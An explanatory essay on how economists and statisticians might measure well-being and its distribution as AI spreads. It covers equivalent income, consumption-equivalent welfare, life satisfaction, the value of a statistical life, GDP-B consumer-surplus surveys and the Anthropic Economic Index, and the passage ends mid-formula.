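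Most of the indices Fleurbaey describes, like Alkire and Foster's method, need several facts about the same person. In 2009 the Stiglitz commission urged statistical offices to provide the information needed to combine measures of different parts of life. A dashboard assembled from separate sources does not link those measures for each person. If Gallup finds more lonely people and a labour survey finds more people without enough work, nobody can tell whether they are the same people. To find out, a statistical office would have to ask one sample of people about their income, work, health and loneliness, and survey them again as AI spreads.

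## How can different parts of a life be weighed against each other?

Even if a survey showed what each person had lost as AI spread, statisticians would still need a rate of exchange between, for example, a job and an income to tell whether that person was better or worse off overall.

A computer could derive the weights from patterns in the data, but the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP points out that this leaves the value judgements implicit. Equivalent income, consumption-equivalent welfare and life satisfaction instead rely on what people want or how they feel. They can still give opposite results for the same person, such as a worker who loses a job to AI but whose benefits replace all the lost pay.

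### Equivalent income

Equivalent income is a person's income adjusted for shortfalls in other parts of life, using the trade-offs that person would accept. Someone in poor health would find having good health and their equivalent income exactly as good as their present situation. The more income they would give up to be healthy, the lower their equivalent income.

Fleurbaey gives this formula:

*u* = *f*₁⁻¹( *f*₁(*d*₁) + Σ (*w*ₖ/*w*₁) × [*f*ₖ(*d*ₖ) − *f*ₖ(*r*ₖ)] )

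Here *d*₁ is income and each *d*ₖ is another part of life, such as health or having a job. The functions *f* put each one on a suitable scale, usually a logarithmic one for income. The reference value *r*ₖ is a good or normal level of that part of life, and *w*ₖ/*w*₁ is its weight relative to income. The sum covers everything except income, and *f*₁⁻¹ turns the result back into money.

Suppose a worker earned $40,000 until AI took over the job, and benefits now pay the same amount. Score having a job as 1 and not having one as 0, with 1 as the reference value. If having a job is worth 0.3 in log income, the worker's equivalent income is

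exp(ln 40,000 − 0.3) = 40,000 × 0.741 ≈ $29,600

Disposable income has not changed, but equivalent income has fallen by 26%. Benefits would have to reach about $54,000 to make up for the lost job. The result is sensitive to the weight placed on having a job. If a job were worth 1 unit of log income, equivalent income would be only $14,700.

*Building Indicators for Inclusive Growth and its Sustainability* (Blanchet and Fleurbaey, 2020) lists three ways to estimate such weights. Researchers can observe people's choices, ask what they would pay for a change, or analyse how income and other conditions affect reported life satisfaction. Choices are of limited use here, because few people choose whether AI replaces them. As an example of the satisfaction method, suppose one unit of log income is associated with 0.5 more points of satisfaction, and having a job with 0.15 more. The weight of a job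 relative to a unit of log income is then 0.15/0.5 = 0.3.

The satisfaction method works only if whatever distorts people's answers is unrelated to their income and work. If displaced workers lowered their expectations and reported little dissatisfaction, researchers would underestimate what a job is worth.

The choice of reference values matters when people want different things. Suppose Ann and Ben both have no job. Ann has $40,000 and values a job at 0.5, while Ben has $30,000 and doesn't mind being out of work. If having a job is the reference, Ann's equivalent income is about $24,300 and Ben's is $30,000, so Ann is worse off. If not having a job is the reference, their equivalent incomes are $40,000 and $30,000, so Ben is worse off. Statisticians would face this choice if AI made paid work unusual. Blanchet and Fleurbaey consider the choice fairly easy for health, because good health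 is a natural reference, but harder for working time, because people can work too much or too little.

Equivalent income is designed not to depend on temperament. A cheerful person and a gloomy one with the same living conditions and preferences have the same equivalent income, even if the cheerful one reports a satisfaction of 9 and the gloomy one 5. Blanchet and Fleurbaey defend this by arguing that public policy need not compensate people for being hard to please.

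Statisticians can put equivalent incomes into Atkinson's measure, which then reflects whether losses in different parts of life fall on the same people. Suppose two people have equivalent incomes of $40,000 and $20,000, and one of them loses a job, which lowers that person's equivalent income by 0.3 in log terms. At an inequality aversion of 2, the measure is about $23,900 if the richer person loses the job and $21,600 if the poorer one does. At an aversion of 1, it is about $24,300 in both cases, so a measure with low aversion can fail to show that losses are concentrated on the same people.

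The expert group's broader option for a headline indicator starts with inequality-adjusted income and reduces it for shortfalls from a benchmark in health and other areas. This approach is related to equivalent income. The group refers to an unpublished 2026 paper by Benoît Decerf, Fleurbaey, Carol Graham and Nora Lustig, *Beyond GDP: a synthetic index to measure multidimensional progress*. Graham and Lustig worked on the group's report, and Decerf and Fleurbaey advised on it. In the five-person society, adjusted income was $43,600 after the AI boom. If life expectancy were two years below the benchmark and people would give up 4% of their income for each extra year, the index would be about $40,200.

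As the group describes it, this index uses national figures, so like the HDI it would not show when several losses fall on the same people. A country also gets no credit for exceeding a benchmark. The index does not yet include work, so if many people lost their jobs but had their pay fully replaced, it would not change unless people's health or another included condition also suffered.

### Consumption-equivalent welfare

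*Beyond GDP? Welfare across Countries and Time* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) combines consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality into one measure of welfare. Jones and Klenow imagine a person who will spend a whole life in one country without knowing whether that life will be rich or poor, long or short. They ask what fraction of US consumption, with everything else in the United States unchanged, would make this person indifferent between living there and living in another given country.

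In the simplest version of their model, the expected value of a life is

*U* = *e* × (*b* + log *c* + *v* − *σ*²/2)

where *e* is life expectancy, *c* is mean consumption, *v* is the value of leisure and *σ*² measures how unequal consumption is. The constant *b* sets how much a year of life is worth apart from what people consume in it. Jones and Klenow choose it so that a 40-year-old American's remaining life is worth $6 million in 2007 prices, in line with research on the value of a statistical life.

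Their main results use detailed household surveys instead of this simple formula. For France in 2005, the table applies their corrections one at a time, with the United States set to 100.

| Correction | France | United States | France's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GDP per person) | | | 67.2 |
| Consumption as a share of income | 79% | 90% | 57.7 |
| Life expectancy, years | 80.1 | 77.4 | 67.4 |
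| Hours worked per person per year | 535 | 877 | 73.2 |
| Inequality of consumption (standard deviation of logs) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 81.1 |
| Inequality of hours worked (standard deviation) | 747 | 1,091 | 91.8 |

France's income is a third below the US level, but its welfare is only 8% below. French lives are 3.5% longer, which raises the score by 17%, the largest positive contribution. Inequality of working hours matters because, under the model's assumptions, the burden of work rises with the square of hours, so one person working 2,000 hours bears a greater burden than two people working 1,000 hours each bear together.

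Across the 13 countries with detailed surveys, welfare and GDP per head have a correlation of 0.98, yet the typical gap between them is about 35%. The correlation is high despite these gaps because the richest of these countries have dozens of times the income of the poorest. GDP is good enough for comparing Malawi with the United States, but much less reliable for comparing two rich countries, or one country before and after an AI boom.

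The consumption correction would matter in a boom driven by investment. *Growth and well-being*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the research, puts Singapore's income at 117% of the US level and its welfare at 57%. Singaporeans worked long hours and consumed less than half of what the country produced. If a country spent most of its gains from AI on more data centres, its income would also overstate its people's welfare, at least until the investment paid off.

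Jones and Klenow assume that free time is always welcome and that a job has no value beyond its pay, which causes a problem when people lose their jobs. Under these assumptions, a worker who stops working 1,800 hours a year and still spends $40,000 is as well off as someone who works those hours and spends about $78,500. In the earlier example, the same worker's equivalent income is only $29,600. The assumptions may suit people who chose to retire, but they would count mass unemployment as a large gain in welfare if benefits replaced the lost pay.

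The model also applies one set of preferences to everyone and gives a year of life less weight in poor countries. Life expectancy was about 61 years in South Africa and 50 in Malawi, yet adjusting for it lowers South Africa's score by 43% and Malawi's by only 32%. Jones and Klenow call this effect extreme and show that valuing lives at the US rate gives much larger losses in poor countries. An AI-designed malaria drug would look far more valuable at that rate.

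The method leaves out non-fatal illness, pollution, crime and political freedom. It counts inequality only because an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. When utility is logarithmic, this has the same effect as Atkinson's measure with an inequality aversion of 1.

In recent European research, using equivalent income also narrows the gap with the United States. Da Costa (2025), in *Beyond GDP and Life Expectancy*, develops a version that reflects inequality in income and length of life. Benczur, Cariboni and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing across the Atlantic*, find that the European Union had overtaken the United States by 2022 on an equivalent income that includes life expectancy and income inequality. Some of the EU's lead may be temporary, because the pandemic shortened American lives more than European ones. They also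 find that the United States is well ahead in resources for the future, partly because it has grown faster.

### Life satisfaction

Researchers can also ask people directly how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. Nobody then has to choose which parts of life to include or how to weight them. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports that almost 90% of OECD governments now ask this question. The British Treasury's guidance on appraising policies implicitly treats life satisfaction as the goal.

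The unit for comparing policies is the wellbeing-year, which is one point on the scale for one person for one year. Suppose AI displaces 1,000 workers and each is one point less satisfied for two years, a loss of 2,000 wellbeing-years. If the same technology makes 150,000 users 0.02 points more satisfied for a year, it adds 3,000, so the total rises by 1,000. But a survey would need tens of thousands of respondents to detect a change of 0.02 points, so the losses would be much easier to measure than the gains.

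Adding up points also assumes that a point means the same to different people and in different years. In many countries, average life satisfaction has stayed flat through decades of economic growth, even though richer people are more satisfied than poorer people at any given time. This is the Easterlin paradox. One explanation is that people get used to better lives and feel no happier. Another is that they feel happier but score their lives more strictly, because their idea of the best possible life has improved.

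*Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) uses people's memories to correct for their scoring their lives more strictly than they used to. Suppose people rated their satisfaction 7 ten years ago and rate it 7 again today, but now give their life ten years ago a 6. If they remember correctly, a 7 on the old scale equals a 6 on today's, so their satisfaction has risen by one point even though the published series shows no change. The actual method also allows for errors of memory.

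Prati and Senik applied this correction to US surveys from 1959 to 2008. The corrected series rises roughly in parallel with GDP per head, though how closely depends on how they assume people rescale. In Ukraine, average reported satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected measure shows serious harm from the Russian invasion. The corrected measure also falls during the pandemic in 2020, when reported satisfaction barely changed in many countries. In surveys that follow the same people over time, life events explain 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in the corrected measure as in reported satisfaction.

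These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Easterlin argued that people asked about past feelings judge their past circumstances instead, so someone who used to be poor may remember being less happy than they actually were. Prati and Senik accept that no study has yet separated the two explanations and think both may be partly true.

*Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a way to test whether the satisfaction scale has stretched without relying on people's memories. Dissatisfied people are more likely to leave a job or a partner. If a one-point difference in reported satisfaction now stands for a different amount of happiness, it should predict such decisions less well than it used to. The post presents its results as evidence against growing happiness. The test would not detect a change that moved the whole scale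 up without stretching it.

Rescaling could hide both gains and losses from AI. If AI doubled what people thought possible in a good life, their reported satisfaction might stay flat even as they became better off. It might also stay flat if millions lost their jobs and lowered their standards, even though they were suffering. Statistical offices could prepare by regularly asking people to rate both their current life and their life as it was a few years earlier.

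### How much priority do people want the less satisfied to have?

Adding up wellbeing-years gives the same value to a one-point gain in life satisfaction whether a person starts at 3 or at 8. Layard and Oparina asked the British public whether it agrees. YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 adults in August 2025. Respondents rated their own life satisfaction, saw how the population's answers were distributed, and then used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how important it was to help someone move up one point from different starting levels. The survey fixed the step from 2 to 3 at 100, because very few people report satisfaction below 2.

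| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median importance | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

These answers imply an inequality aversion of 0.48, which is close to adding up the square roots of people's satisfaction scores. An extra dollar usually raises a poor person's satisfaction more than a rich person's, and this aversion is in addition to that effect because it applies to satisfaction itself.

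The weights can reverse a decision. If AI raises the satisfaction of 1,500 people from 8 to 9 and lowers that of 1,000 people from 4 to 3, total satisfaction rises by 500 points. With the survey's weights, the gain is 1,500 × 50 = 75,000 and the loss is 1,000 × 83 = 83,000, so the change does more harm than good. But the survey asked only about improvements, and people might give losses even more weight.

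Many respondents struggled with the task, and 21% said the questions made no sense at all. Estimated aversion was −0.10 for that group and 0.61 for those who found the questions completely clear, so Layard and Oparina think 0.48 may be too low. The sliders also stopped at 100, so respondents could not rate helping a more satisfied person as more important than the step from 2 to 3.

The way researchers ask the question affects the weights even more. Cooper and colleagues offered 300 British adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, a move from 8 to 10 is worth between 2 and about 13 in their results, but more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's. People's choices between gambles may partly reflect fear of a bad outcome for themselves, which is different from concern for others. Until researchers explain the gap, any weights a government takes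 from the public will depend largely on the survey method it chooses.

The answers also vary between people. Respondents who scored their own lives at 10 had an inequality aversion of 0.14, compared with 0.53 for those at 7. Adults under 35 were more averse to inequality than those over 55. The median does not show this disagreement, and some of it may reflect different moral views, which averaging survey answers cannot resolve.

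### One index for each view of a good society

Because people disagree morally in this way, Fleurbaey wants a separate index for each reasonable school of thought. He excludes only views that are inconsistent or rest on principles such as racism. Each remaining school has to choose how to compare people's lives and how to combine them into a result for society.

**Egalitarians** compare people's living conditions and focus on the worst off. Equivalent income is a suitable measure of those conditions. Prioritarianism, a milder version, gives the worst off extra weight but still counts everyone else.

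**Libertarians** use the ratio of disposable to market income, and also focus on whoever does worst by that standard.

**Meritocrats** care about opportunities. Their index replaces each person's equivalent income with the average for everyone from the same background, so it ignores inequality between people who share a background.

**Utilitarians** add up everyone's life satisfaction.

Suppose an AI boom affects four people as follows, with incomes in thousands of dollars. The call-centre worker loses their job, but benefits and odd jobs replace the lost pay.

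| | Parents | Market income | Disposable income | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Graduates | 100 → 400 | 75 → 280 | 8 → 8.5 |
| Lawyer | Graduates | 80 → 80 | 60 → 60 | 7 → 7 |
| Electrician | Not graduates | 50 → 80 | 40 → 60 | 7 → 8 |
| Call-centre worker | Not graduates | 32 → 5 | 30 → 30 | 6 → 5 |

If a job is again worth 0.3 in log income, the call-centre worker's equivalent income falls from 30 to 22. Simple versions of the four indices then give these results:

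| School | Index | Before | After | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Lowest equivalent income | 30 | 22 | Worse |
| Libertarian | Lowest ratio of disposable to market income | 0.75 | 0.70 | Worse |
| Meritocratic | Average equivalent income of the worse-off background | 35 | 41 | Better |
| Utilitarian | Total life satisfaction | 28 | 28.5 | Better |

Egalitarians and libertarians both judge that the boom made society worse, egalitarians because of what happened to the call-centre worker and libertarians because the founder's average tax rate rose from 25% to 30%. Taxing the founder more to pay for new jobs could improve the egalitarian index but would lower the libertarian one.

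People within each school also disagree. A prioritarian who applied Atkinson's measure to the four equivalent incomes would find an improvement with an inequality aversion of 2 (from 45 to 49) but a decline with an inequality aversion of 3 (from 43 to 39).

The meritocratic result depends on what counts as background. The electrician's gain outweighs the call-centre worker's loss because their parents had similar educations, which puts them in the same group. But it is hard to justify holding them responsible for the difference between them, since neither could have known twenty years ago which occupation AI would take over first. If occupation counted as background, the call-centre worker would be in a separate group and the meritocratic index would fall too.

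Publishing four indices would let politicians quote whichever looked best, as they can with a dashboard. But each index would apply the same rule every year, so a party that praised the utilitarian index in a boom would find it harder to ignore in a slump.

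## How can gains from new and free AI services be counted, and for whom?

Most of the measures described so far start from income adjusted for inflation, so they miss much of the benefit of a new medicine or a free chatbot. Economists have tried to estimate that benefit from what people pay for safety and from how much money they would accept to give up a service. Both methods measure the benefit in dollars, and the same service is usually worth more dollars to a rich person than to a poor one.

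### What real GDP does with a new good

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) use the death of the banker Nathan Rothschild to show that having more of the existing goods is no substitute for a new one. Rothschild was the richest person in the world in the 1830s, with a fortune equal to about 0.6% of Britain's national income. He died in 1836, aged 58, of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today.

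Real GDP barely reflects such a change. Statisticians calculate its growth by weighting the growth in the quantity of each good by that good's share of spending. A new drug has almost no share at first, and the calculation leaves out the drop from being unavailable at any price to its first market price.

Statisticians can partly correct for this by adjusting prices for quality. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes a study in which two MIT researchers used AI to read nearly a century of Sears catalogues. They found that Americans' consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold under existing price indices. The adjustment works for a better dress or vacuum cleaner, because earlier versions had prices, but not for the first antibiotic.

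A new good can lower measured growth. In Trammell and Jones's example, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend more of their money on music. Once they spend equally on food and music, real GDP grows by 3% a year. As music takes up nearly all their spending, growth approaches 1%.

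At 3% a year, real GDP is 4.4 times as large after 50 years. Without the quartets, it would be 11.5 times as large. Yet people have the same amount of food in both cases, and with the quartets they also have music.

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) argues that AI could have the same effect by making today's goods very cheap while people turn to new goods whose supply grows slowly. Measures based on real consumption, such as Jones and Klenow's, also have this problem.

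### Inferring living standards from the price of safety

Trammell and Jones avoid listing goods by starting from the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. In a simple example from *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* (Faster, Please!), workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, so the value of a statistical life is $1,000 × 10,000 = $10 million.

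A person will demand more money to accept the same risk if they value life more highly or if an extra dollar means little to them. Trammell and Jones separate these two effects. Let *W* be lifetime utility, the wellbeing a person expects from the rest of their life, and let *m* be the marginal utility of consumption, the extra wellbeing from spending one more dollar.

1. A small added risk of death, *p*, costs the person *p* × *W* in expected wellbeing.
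2. A payment of *x* dollars adds *x* × *m*.
3. If the payment is just enough, the two are equal, so *x*/*p* = *W*/*m*. The left side is the value of a statistical life (*VSL*).
4. Therefore *W* = *VSL* × *m*, and the growth rate of *W* is the growth rate of *VSL* plus the growth rate of *m*.

Nobody can observe *m*, but interest rates contain information about how fast it changes. Suppose savers earn 5% a year and prefer wellbeing now to wellbeing next year by 1%, which economists call the rate of time preference. If an extra dollar were going to be worth as much next year as it is now, they would save more. They are content with their saving only if the value of an extra dollar is falling by about 4% a year. In general, *m* grows at the rate of time preference (*ρ*) minus the interest rate (*i*), which gives

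growth of *W* = growth of *VSL* + *ρ* − *i*

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones put the three numbers at 6.0%, 1% and 4.7%. These imply that lifetime utility grew by 2.3% a year, or almost sevenfold over the period. They don't need to correct for inflation, because it raises the growth rate of the value of a statistical life and the interest rate by the same amount, so it cancels out.

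That version combines the extra pay young men received for dangerous work between 1940 and 1980 with the US Department of Transportation's 2024 figure of $13.7 million for the value of a statistical life. A second version assumes that this value rose in line with income, and gives a rise of just over fivefold. The conventional method, which takes growth in real consumption and assumes that each extra dollar adds less wellbeing than the last, gives only about a doubling.

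The choice of interest rate could overturn the result. The table uses the second version and starts from the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government.

| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| 1 point higher (Trammell and Jones's choice) | 5.1 |
| 2 points higher | 2.2 |
| 3 points higher | 1.0 |
| 4 points higher | 0.4 |

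Because the effect compounds over 84 years, each extra percentage point in the rate divides the result by about 2.3. At 4 points above the Treasury bill rate, the fivefold rise becomes a fall of more than half. Trammell and Jones add one point because investors accept a low return on Treasury bills for their convenience. Many households borrow at much higher rates, and it isn't obvious which rate best reflects how they value a future dollar.

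The timing of the gains is also odd. In the first version, they all came before 1980. Lifetime utility then fell by 0.5% a year, or about 20% by 2024, even though those decades brought the internet and the smartphone. Joining two data series may have caused this pattern. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, an earlier account of the method, Trammell doubted that current government figures could usefully extend the series, because different ways of estimating the value of a statistical life produce such different numbers.

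People might also pay more for safety because they fear death more, for example if they have stopped believing in heaven. So the fivefold rise is weak evidence about how much better life has become, though the argument that conventional methods understate the gains from new goods doesn't depend on that rise.

Trammell and Jones suggest that benefits of AI missing from GDP may appear in the value of a statistical life. A constant error in the interest rate would matter less when comparing growth before and after AI, since it would affect both equally. But economists would need consistent estimates every few years, and estimates for the whole population still would not show whose lives had improved.

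### Paying people to give up AI

A team centered on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab developed GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) to measure the benefit of particular goods. The team estimates consumer surplus by asking people whether they would give up a good for a certain sum. People's answers are net of the good's price, because someone who gives up a $20 subscription also saves $20.

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American AI users on the online platform Prolific, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. The survey offered each person one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month, and they answered yes or no.

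The researchers then fitted a curve to the share of people who refused at each price. The median value is the price that half of users would refuse. The mean is the area under the curve up to $500, so each extra dollar offered adds the share of users who would still refuse at that price. Multiplying the mean by 12 months and by the number of users aged 18 to 64 gives the national total.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
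|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | About $3 | About $11 |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that a further survey in July 2026 put the total at $183 billion. The number of users had grown since March, while the average value per user had fallen slightly.

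Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare these totals with the roughly $14 billion that AI companies earned from consumers worldwide in 2025, and conclude that users receive most of the value. Their total could be too low, since 12% of people refused to go without AI even for $500, and the calculation ignores any value above that amount. It could also be too high, because the offers were hypothetical.

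Estimates for 2024 nearly doubled between March and August 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Q&A* (2025) gave around $50 billion in March. By August, a newspaper article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), gave $97 billion.

The large gap between the mean and the median matters more for working out who benefits. In slides on the $97 billion estimate, Collis reports that 44% of users would have given up AI for a month for $1, while 12% would have refused $400. A minority of users therefore accounts for most of the total. If every user in March 2026 had valued AI at the median, the total would have been $16 billion instead of $172 billion.

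An earlier GDP-B study, *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), did use the median. It surveyed 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries and found that the median user wanted $31 to leave Facebook for a month. The researchers told people that they might be chosen to receive the money if they deactivated their accounts, and Meta, which owns Facebook and employed several of the researchers, could check that they did. An AI company could run the same experiment on its own service, although its users could switch to a competitor's.

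People can place a high value on AI even if it has made them worse off overall. A translator who has lost most clients to AI, and depends on it to keep the rest, might refuse $500 to give it up and so be counted among the biggest winners. A student whose classmates all use AI might also demand a lot to give it up alone, yet prefer that nobody had it. The GDP-B team accepts that its method captures only the benefits.

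The total also can't simply be added to GDP, because GDP may already include some of it. Nearly half of the people surveyed in 2026 used AI at work, and if it helped them earn more, their answers may include that extra income.

### Why dollar values favour the rich

Suppose one person earns $200,000 a year and values an AI service at $2,000, while another earns $20,000 and values it at $400. The richer person receives 83% of the total $2,400 gain, but that person's gain equals 1% of their income, while the poorer person's equals 2%. Adding up the gains in dollars therefore makes the service appear to benefit mainly the richer person, even though it matters more to the poorer one.

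Weighting the gains by inequality aversion, as in Atkinson's measure, corrects for this. At an aversion of 0.43, the level implied by Okun's leaky bucket, the richer person's gain still counts for nearly twice as much as the poorer person's. The two gains count equally at about 0.7, and at 1 the poorer person's gain counts for twice as much.

The bias could affect policy. Collis has suggested that governments use GDP-B to put a dollar figure on the effects of AI regulation. A regulator might have to restrict one of two services. The first is worth $2,000 to one person who earns $200,000, and the second is worth $400 to each of four people who earn $20,000. If the regulator compared the totals, it would protect the first service, because $2,000 is more than $1,600.

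OpenAI uses dollar values to choose what to test its AI models on. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans what they would have paid in 2025 for a perfect digital assistant to help with activities such as managing money or finding childcare. The answers imply a national total of $1.7 trillion a year. OpenAI then set the number of test tasks for each activity in proportion to its dollar value.

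This figure measures benefit much less reliably than the GDP-B totals do, because the assistant doesn't exist. Each person also valued up to 30 activities one at a time. The average answers for all 148 activities add up to about $6,400 a year, almost a third of a $20,000 income, but nobody had to fit that sum into a budget.

Government services and civic obligations, which include using social services, accounted for less than 3% of the total value. Yet Yang and colleagues note that paperwork keeps many eligible households from claiming benefits. An AI assistant that filled out the forms might get a poor family thousands of dollars, but a family with no savings can't offer to pay much for it in advance. The researchers recruited people to match the US income distribution, then excluded just over half of them for failing comprehension or attention checks. They did not publish results by income.

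### What the surveys show about rich and poor

The evidence on older digital services is encouraging for poorer users. In the 13-country study, people in poorer and richer areas put similar dollar values on Facebook, so it was worth more to poorer users relative to their incomes. Poorer countries also benefited more relative to income. As a share of GDP per head, the value of ten popular services, including Google Search and YouTube, was about two percentage points lower for every extra $10,000 of GDP per head.

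The result within countries is less certain, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred people's wealth from where they seemed to live. Mistakes in that inference would make rich and poor users look more alike than they are.

Collis points out that Elon Musk gets the same Google search as everyone else, but AI companies often reserve their strongest models for people who pay. A quarter of the users surveyed in March 2026 had a paid subscription, either their own or their employer's.

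In that survey, people with higher incomes were slightly more likely to refuse the money. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how often people used AI, whether they used it at work and whether they had a subscription. But the comparison without these controls is the relevant one for measuring who gains, because richer people may gain more by using AI more.

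The survey also left out people who had never used AI, whose direct benefit is zero. If 80% of people who earn $200,000 use the service in the example above, but only 40% of people who earn $20,000 do, the average gain, including non-users, is 0.8% of income in both groups. This is true even though each poorer user still gains twice as much relative to income as each richer user.

### Different prices for different households

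AI will also affect households through the prices of ordinary goods. Suppose it makes legal, financial and other professional services 40% cheaper, while demand from data centres helps push up the cost of housing, food and energy by 5%. Other prices stay the same.

| | Poorer household | Richer household |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Share spent on professional services | 5% | 25% |
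| Share spent on housing, food and energy | 65% | 35% |
| Change in cost of living | +1.3% | −8.3% |

A standard consumer price index weights each good by its share of all spending, so households that spend more have more influence on it. In this example, the index would fall by 6.3%. If both households' incomes rose by 3%, a statistician who used this index would conclude that each could buy about 10% more. In fact, the richer household could buy 12% more and the poorer one less than 2% more.

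BEA's inflation rates for each tenth of households would show a difference like this one, but they would still miss free services. The GDP-B framework, which Brynjolfsson (2025) outlines, includes them by using a reservation price, the price at which a person would stop buying the good. It counts a new free service as a fall in price from that level to zero.

Statisticians could make this adjustment for each income group. If the AI service worth $400 to someone on $20,000 were free, it would lower that person's cost of living by about 2%, more than offsetting the 1.3% rise in the table. The adjustment would be wrong for anyone in the group who didn't use the service.

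Trammell thinks a deeper problem would remain even with a perfect survey of new goods. People buy different things as they grow richer, so no single index can correctly compare very different incomes. The problem arises when comparing one household over time and when comparing rich and poor households in the same year. Separate indices for each income group should work reasonably well over a few years, but they would be much less reliable if AI made everyone several times richer.

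### The missing data

GDP-B surveys would need to be much larger to show gains by income group. Only 173 people in the March 2026 survey had family incomes below $25,000. Each saw one of seven possible offers, so about 25 people saw each offer, far too few to estimate the group's average value precisely. Researchers would also have to include non-users and report each group's gain as a share of its income. Asking the same people about their jobs and pay would help identify cases like the translator's.

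The safety-based method requires estimates of the value of a statistical life for each income group over time. Comparing growth rates would avoid the bias towards the rich, because it would measure each group's lifetime utility against its own past. But the formula would tend to overstate the gains for the many poorer people who can't borrow at ordinary interest rates. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) reports that the vast majority of countries have no reliable estimates of their own, even at the national level.

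GDP-B may also get harder to apply as AI improves. Collis says the method works poorly for goods people can't live without, such as health care, because people struggle to say whether they would need $1 million or $10 million to give one up. For such goods, the team prefers to ask how much a year's improvement is worth. If AI became that important, surveys could ask people how much money they would accept to go back to last year's models. But the surveys are expensive, and US statistical agencies' budgets have been shrinking for years.

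## What do records of AI use show about who gains?

Surveys that ask people what AI is worth to them reach only a few thousand users at a time. AI companies hold records of millions of conversations. These records can show what kinds of work people use AI for and in which countries, but they don't contain anyone's pay, profits or bills, so evidence about who benefits has to come from other sources.

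### How a conversation becomes a statistic

The Anthropic Economic Index, published since 2025, covers the use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Until early 2026, each issue drew on about a million conversations. Claude matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. The task determines the occupation, so fixing a bug, for example, counts as software development.

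Since August 2025 the index has also recorded the country of use, and Anthropic has a public dashboard that covers every US state. To protect privacy, the company leaves out the task breakdown for countries with fewer than 200 sampled conversations and hides any task that is too rare in a given country.

In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added measures of skill, task complexity, Claude's autonomy, success, and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. It gets these measures by asking Claude the same questions about every conversation in the sample. The latest issue, with data up to early June 2026, also records what each conversation produced, such as a report or an explanation.

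The index identifies the occupation that usually does a task, which may not be the user's own. A baker who gets help with the shop's website counts as a web developer. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage records, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

### Who uses Claude, and for what

An early issue of the index found that use was concentrated in a few regions and a few tasks, as with earlier technologies. Use has since spread to lower-paid work. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Fan and Nguyen (2026), tracks this change through five issues of the index. Between January 2025 and February 2026, computing's share of conversations fell by 4.9 percentage points, while education's share rose by 4.1 points and sales' by 2.7. The average US wage in the occupations the conversations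 related to fell by 5.5%, to $77,845.

AI use per conversation is still heavier in well-paid work. In the latest issue, work conversations in the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as those in the worst-paid third. Users in the best-paid group also went back and forth with Claude more often.

Anthropic began its survey in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 people's answers to their use of Claude. In the survey, 86% said AI had made them faster, 69% said it had improved the quality of their work, and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

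People who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects than people who worked through tasks with it. The difference remained after Anthropic accounted for how long they had used Claude, so the enthusiasm of early adopters alone doesn't explain it. People with at least 15 years of work experience gave lower estimates of the share of their tasks AI could do than people in their first year of work, by about 10 percentage points.

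The survey is not representative, as Anthropic acknowledges. About 30% of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% of respondents were women. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, so people who had given up on AI, or had lost a job to it and stopped using it, are probably missing.

### The concentration index

Fan and Nguyen use the index to ask whether the time AI saves goes mainly to well-paid occupations. They rank a country's occupations by wage and compare each one's share of workers with its share of the time saved. These are the figures for the United States in February 2026:

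| Occupations, from lowest to highest paid | Share of workers | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary, service, sales and farm work | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Clerical | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Machine operation and crafts | 13.9% | 0.9% |
| Technicians | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| Professionals | 23.2% | 83.6% |
| Managers | 11.7% | 5.7% |

Technicians have no share because of a quirk in the classification, which counts their tasks as professional work.

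The concentration index turns such a table into one number:

index = (2/*μ*) × Σ *g* × *e* × (*R* − ½)

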